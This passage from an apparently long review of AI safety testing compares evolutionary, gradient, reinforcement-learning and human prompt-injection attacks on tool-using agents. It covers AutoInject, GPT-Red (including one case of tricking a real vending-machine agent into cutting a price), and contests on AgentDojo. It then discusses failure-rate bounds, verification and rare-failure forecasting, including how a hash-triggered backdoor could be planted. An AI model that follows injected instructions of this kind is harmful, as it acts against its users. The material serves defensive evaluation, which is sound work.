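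This study provides less evidence about which automated family is best, because the researchers generally chose one automated attack for each defence. On the one defence where they tried two, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. They nevertheless call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work with the text directly. Since the gradient attack did well against the only defence they used it on, that judgement seems to rest on wider experience with GCG, which is slow and needs a lot of tuning.

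Their search is a genetic algorithm in which a language model writes the mutations. It keeps several separate populations and a MAP-Elites grid sorted by length and diversity. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives some earlier attacks with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new ones. Another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The researchers also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and concluded that the exact choice of algorithm probably matters little.

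The researchers ran an online contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search both attacked AI agents in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks involving tools such as email and calendars. They shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios with a success |
|---|---|
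| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |

The search did clearly worse than the crowd but about as well as a dedicated individual. It succeeded in 20 of the 29 scenarios and the best participant in about 22, a difference too small to mean much. The search did better than the other two people who attempted all 29, but people needed fewer queries overall.

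The crowd's result combines up to several hundred people per scenario, while the search had only one run. The researchers think more runs would help a lot, because results varied greatly between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because runs would tend to fail on the same hard scenarios. Longer runs would probably help less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

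The two sides also had different incentives. A successful participant earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, which gave participants a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked. They could also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The researchers acknowledge this uneven effort and say that the cost of a person's attempt is hard to compare with a machine's.

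### Evolution, gradients and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

An evolutionary search improves the prompts it stores and usually leaves the model that writes them unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts that model's weights after each batch of prompts, making it more likely to write prompts like the best ones.

Chen and colleagues use this approach in AutoInject, which trains a small language model to write suffixes for prompt injections. An attack succeeds only if the target agent makes one particular tool call with the right details, and nearly every early attempt fails. AutoInject therefore also asks a second model how likely each new suffix is to be better than the best one so far, and includes that probability in the reward. If Rᵢ is the reward for suffix i in a batch, training depends on

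$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose four suffixes all fail, but their probabilities of being better than the previous best are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If these probabilities are the rewards, their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.17. The last suffix's normalized reward is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6, so training makes suffixes like the last one more likely. With a pass-or-fail reward, all four would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the batch.

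Chen and colleagues tested several methods against two small open models on the same 80 AgentDojo tasks. The random search in the table keeps the best suffix so far and changes part of it at random. In the tree search, a language model proposes variations and drops the weak ones.

| Method | Qwen 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no search | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
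| Random search | 30.0% | 26.25% |
| Tree search | 36.6% | – |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

Evolutionary search did about as well as reinforcement learning here, and it beat random search by eight tasks on one model and seven on the other. With only 80 tasks, each rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the advantage over random search is probably real but not certain.

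GCG did badly even though it was the only method that used gradients. Chen and colleagues blame its objective, because making a model more likely to begin with words of agreement doesn't make it more likely to call the right tool. They also took the GCG and tree-search figures from an earlier thesis instead of running those methods themselves. This result is therefore weak evidence against gradients in general, especially since the agent-improved gradient attacks in *Claudini* succeeded on every harmless injection against a much larger model trained to resist them.

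The more careful test used a harder target, GPT-5-nano, on AgentDojo's 144 banking tasks. The evolutionary search was a reconstruction of the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose code is not public. AutoInject and the evolutionary search used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to write attacks and the same model to compare or score them. Both had a limit of 260 queries per task and took similar amounts of time. The table includes results for AutoInject with parts removed.

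| Method | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|
| AutoInject | 36.6% |
| AutoInject without comparisons | 25.0% |
| AutoInject without training | 19.4% |
| AutoInject without either | 17.4% |
| Random search | 16.0% |
| Evolutionary search | 13.9% |

Every method that left the writer's weights unchanged succeeded on between 14% and 19% of tasks, so most of AutoInject's advantage must come from training. Evolutionary search did no better than random search, although it did do better on the two smaller models.

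The most likely reason is that a small model wrote the mutations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them, with access to the target's full responses and 800 queries. With those advantages, it succeeded on 75% of a different set of tasks against GPT-5 Mini, the next larger model in the same family, without added defences. Chen and colleagues agree that the stronger mutator probably helped. Training helps a weak model most, so their test shows that reinforcement learning works better when both methods have to use a small model. It doesn't show which would work better if both used a strong one.

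### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much larger effort to train an attacker of the same name. OpenAI says the training used about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text).

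GPT-Red learns by self-play, using reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. OpenAI trains it together with a varied group of defending models, in simulated settings where the attacker controls something specific, such as the body of an email or part of a file. GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

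OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. OpenAI says GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50. This shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a real system, but it is a single case.

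OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also says that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

These are large improvements, but all the figures come from the developer, which doesn't say how many scenarios or attempts they are based on. The 0.05% also measures resistance to the attacker whose prompts the model had trained on, even if the test settings were new. A different kind of attacker might do better. Meta-SecAlign, another model trained to resist injections, had a reported failure rate of 2% against a fixed set of attacks. The evolutionary search in *The Attacker Moves Second* raised that rate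 to 96%.

GPT-Red's training is much more adaptive than training on a fixed set, so GPT-5.6 will probably hold up better than Meta-SecAlign did. But self-play left serious gaps in KataGo's play. An independent evolutionary search against GPT-5.6 would be a good way to look for similar gaps.

### Why the two human comparisons disagree

People beat evolutionary search by 100% to 69% in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then lost to GPT-Red by 84% to 13% nine months later. The two tests differed in several important ways, so these results don't show that automated attackers overtook people in that time.

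The 100% figure counts a scenario as a success if any participant succeeded in it. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many people produced its 13%, how many attempts they made or whether it combined their results. In the original contest, 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models. If the 13% combines the results of a group that size, people did very badly, but if it is an average per person, a large group might have succeeded in many more scenarios.

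The targets also differed. The 29 scenarios in the earlier test covered several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with defences that turned out to be weak. OpenAI's test used only GPT-5.1 and copied a contest in which only 0.5% to 8.5% of people's attempts succeeded, depending on the model. In most of that contest's scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether its copy kept this rule.

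The biggest difference was probably between the automated attackers. The evolutionary search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario and used a general-purpose model to write its mutations. GPT-Red, unlike the human attackers, had a training run comparable to those for major products, and it trained against a group of models that may have included some closely related to its target.

These results are compatible, because a crowd can outperform a search that uses little compute, and an attacker trained with a great deal of compute can outperform people on a task close to the one it trained for. Neither test compares GPT-Red with an evolutionary search. The contest that OpenAI copied now runs regularly and had rounds as recently as August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its organisers could enter both kinds of automated attacker alongside people, with the same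 scenarios, number of attempts and judge.

### Scripts and persistence

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site run by their company, Dreadnode. Crucible offers security puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

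Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Both groups tried puzzles of similar difficulty. Based on the published rates for each puzzle, manual users would still have solved about 48% if they had attempted the same mix as automated users. Skill is a more serious concern, because people who can write an attack script probably know more about security.

Persistence may matter even more. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, and one automated session succeeded only on its 614th attempt. But Mulla and colleagues initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between people who kept trying and people who stopped early.

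Mulla and colleagues recommend using human creativity to find a promising idea and automation to explore variations on it. This advice is sensible, but their data don't clearly support it. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. This doesn't show that combining is worse, because people may have combined the two mainly on puzzles they had already failed to solve. Automation here meant any kind of script, including simple brute force, so the result is evidence for making many attempts rather than for evolutionary search.

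### Choosing an approach

Evolutionary search best suits a tester who can see only the target's outputs, has a good language model to write mutations, and lacks the resources to train an attacker. A tester with access to the weights should probably also run a gradient attack, to catch failures that fluent prompts miss. Gradient attacks are usually the better starting point for images, where gradients are more dependable.

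The costs in the table come from particular experiments and don't measure equal amounts of work.

| Approach | Access needed | Cost | Readability | Diversity | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights of the target, or of an open model if the attack transfers | About 256,000 candidates for one GCG run | Mostly gibberish | Low, since most runs attach text to a fixed request | All 50 harmless injections against a defended 70-billion-parameter model, with agent-improved algorithms |
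| Evolutionary search | Outputs only, though token probabilities help | Up to 800 queries per scenario in *The Attacker Moves Second* | Good if a language model writes the mutations | Depends on how the search defines variety; the researchers noticed no completely new tactics | 69% of 29 scenarios, about the same as a strong individual |
| Trained attacker | Outputs only, but usually a copy or simulation of the target for practice | From 260 queries and about 1.5 hours per task for AutoInject to a major training run for GPT-Red | Varies; some of AutoInject's suffixes are nonsense | Often low unless training rewards variety | 36.6% against 13.9% for evolution in the matched test by Chen and colleagues |
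| People | A chat window or similar interface | About $1.50 to $1.90 per attack for crowdworkers in 2022; $40,000 in prizes for the 2026 paper's contest | High | High across a large group, though a few people do most of the work | 100% of the same 29 scenarios, with all participants combined |

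## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that finds nothing shows only that the method used, with the budget it had, found no failure. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or never reaches the true maximum. If a search does find an input that makes the model fail, anyone with access to the model can confirm the failure by running that input again.

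*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a 256-bit number called a hash. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so if a model misbehaved only on inputs with one particular hash, no realistic search would find the flaw. But someone could plant the flaw by picking a secret input, computing its hash, and building the model to misbehave on inputs with that hash. They could then use the secret input to trigger the failure on their first attempt.

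### Random testing and the 3/N bound

Random testing supports a more general conclusion. Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from the requests a model will receive, and none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 10,000 clean draws, the bound is 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.03%.

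Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10 million takes 30 million draws with no detected failures. The bound covers only failures that the judge detects, so if the judge detects half of all failures, the bound on the total rate after N such draws doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

The 3/N bound doesn't apply to a guided search, because the candidates are neither independent nor typical of real requests. For example, the two-unit network from the section on symbolic analysis fails on 42% of its input square. But a search that starts on the flat part at (0.1, 0.3), changes each input by at most 0.1, and moves only when the score improves could try 10,000 candidates without finding a failure. The formula would bound the failure rate at 0.03%, although two or three random draws would probably have found a failure.

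A good search is biased toward inputs the model is more likely to handle badly. Finding no harmful outputs in 10,000 searched candidates may therefore be better evidence of safety than finding none in 10,000 random inputs, but there is no general formula for how much better.

The bound on the failure rate also does not limit what an attacker can do. A suffix like those GCG finds would practically never appear in an ordinary request, so it adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but an attacker who has found one can use it repeatedly.

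### Small rates and repeated attempts

OpenAI reported a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol independently had that chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which is 39% for 1,000 attempts and 92% for 5,000.

Real attempts are probably not independent, because 0.05% is an average and some targets may be much weaker than others. Suppose one scenario in 2,000 always fails and the rest never do. The average is still 0.05%, but an attacker limited to one random scenario would have a 0.05% chance of success, however often they tried. An attacker who could try 1,000 different scenarios would again have about a 39% chance. An attacker who learned from each failed attempt might do better.

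*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition by sending each of 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response, but 74% got at least one in 10,000 randomly sampled responses. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

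Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed even against a model that always refused. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged refusals less often than this, at least on Olmo's responses.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary paraphrases could change a request's chance of success by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 paraphrases. Testing one wording thousands of times therefore shows little about how the model would respond to another.

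### Complete verification

A complete verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Given enough time, it either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or returns an input for which it fails. Many verifiers calculate bounds on the output, as in the earlier example with the four quarters of the input square. They split any region where the bounds are inconclusive and repeat the calculation on the parts. Some split the range of an input, and others split on whether a unit is on or off.

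The proof covers only the chosen set of inputs. For an image classifier, this set is often every image whose pixel values each differ from those of one photograph by at most ε, so each photograph needs its own proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks used in the latest annual contest between verifiers. The table lists some of these networks.

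| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the contest, and a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any verifier proved something about it. Even the largest is far smaller than a current language model. Another obstacle is that a verifier needs the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs defined mathematically, and nobody has such a definition of a harmful reply.

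Proofs can also be wrong. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the real network can behave differently when an output is very close to the limit. Verifiers can also have bugs, which one entrant, ACT, checks for by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the outputs stay within its calculated bounds. A reported failure is easier to check. When two verifiers in the contest disagreed, the one that reported a failure had to supply the input, and the organisers ran the network on it.

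Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for the network's extreme outputs and reports that the condition holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range may be wider than the one it finds.

### Estimating rare failures

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a random sample. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, and inputs made of tokens drawn independently from a known distribution, such as one over tokens common in Spanish text. They counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities using about 4.3 billion random inputs, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs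 of the model.

Their first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose inputs are random six-digit strings and a model fails only on 777777, so the true failure rate is 1 in a million. A tester who makes each digit a 7 half the time will draw that string once in 64 draws on average. The string is 0.000064 times as likely in real use as in the tester's draws, so each hit counts as 0.000064 of a failure. Ten hits in 640 draws give an estimate of 10 × 0.000064 / 640, which is 1 in a million.

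Importance sampling depends on a successful search, because the tester needs some idea of which inputs cause failures to choose a useful distribution. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions adapts GCG for this purpose.

The second approach doesn't need any failing inputs. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

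Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both beat plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because its search had found no input that produced them. The recombination method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest tokens.

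Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, could consist of nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, varies them, and raises the threshold. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered than the recombination method's. The recombination method still scored better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, as they might in a safety test.

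Both studies used tiny models, artificial text and single-token outputs. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses from larger open models. They altered a copy of each model to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the difference. Their method matched the results of brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights. It also estimates the risk of only one given prompt, so a tester still has to find the dangerous prompts.

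### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be, based on a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of a particular harmful output, which is often above zero even if the model has refused every time so far. They convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they assume that among the highest scores

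$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold; in this invented example, it halves.

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
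| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester who collected one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no failure, yet the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes a prompt on which the model fails a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Real deployments are much larger. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model.

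Even a test that draws its prompts from the right source can miss a rare, dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that when this happens, the line describes only the other kinds. In one of their experiments, the dangerous kind made up 0.32% of all prompts. At that rate, a random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

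Schwarzer and Niekum also used real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, so the direction of the error seems to depend heavily on the prompts and the behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits it better. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

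### What a developer could claim

Suppose a company tests a bookkeeping assistant for requests that make it pay the wrong amount, and finds none. The claims the company could defend depend on the test.

| Test | Defensible claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random past requests | With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of such requests cause a wrong payment | Future requests resemble past ones, and the judge catches every wrong payment |
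| Evolutionary search with 50,000 queries | This search found no wrong payment | The judge would have caught one |
| The same search, which also found 9 of 10 flaws the company had planted | If the assistant had a flaw like the planted ones, the search would probably have found it | The planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones |
| Complete verification of a small network that approves payments | No input in the stated range breaks the stated rule | The verifier has no bugs, and rounding doesn't change the result |
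| Forecast from 1,000 requests | An estimate, probably within a factor of ten or so, of the worst failure probability among 100,000 | The test includes every dangerous kind of request |

Planting flaws in the model is a fairly easy way to make a fruitless search more informative, because it shows what the search can find. Repeating the search also helps, although runs with the same seeds and mutation model may all miss the same flaw.

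The company should also publish the highest harm score the search reached. If the threshold for a failure was 0.7, a search that reached 0.65 gives much less reason for confidence than one that never got above 0.1. If the score was still rising when the budget ran out, a longer search might have found a failure.

None of these tests would show that the assistant is secure against attackers in general. But several runs of 50,000 queries that find nothing do suggest that an attacker using the same method would usually need more queries than that. The company could make such an attack harder by limiting how many requests each customer can send. A limit would do little against an attacker who develops the attack on a similar model and needs only a few attempts on the real one.
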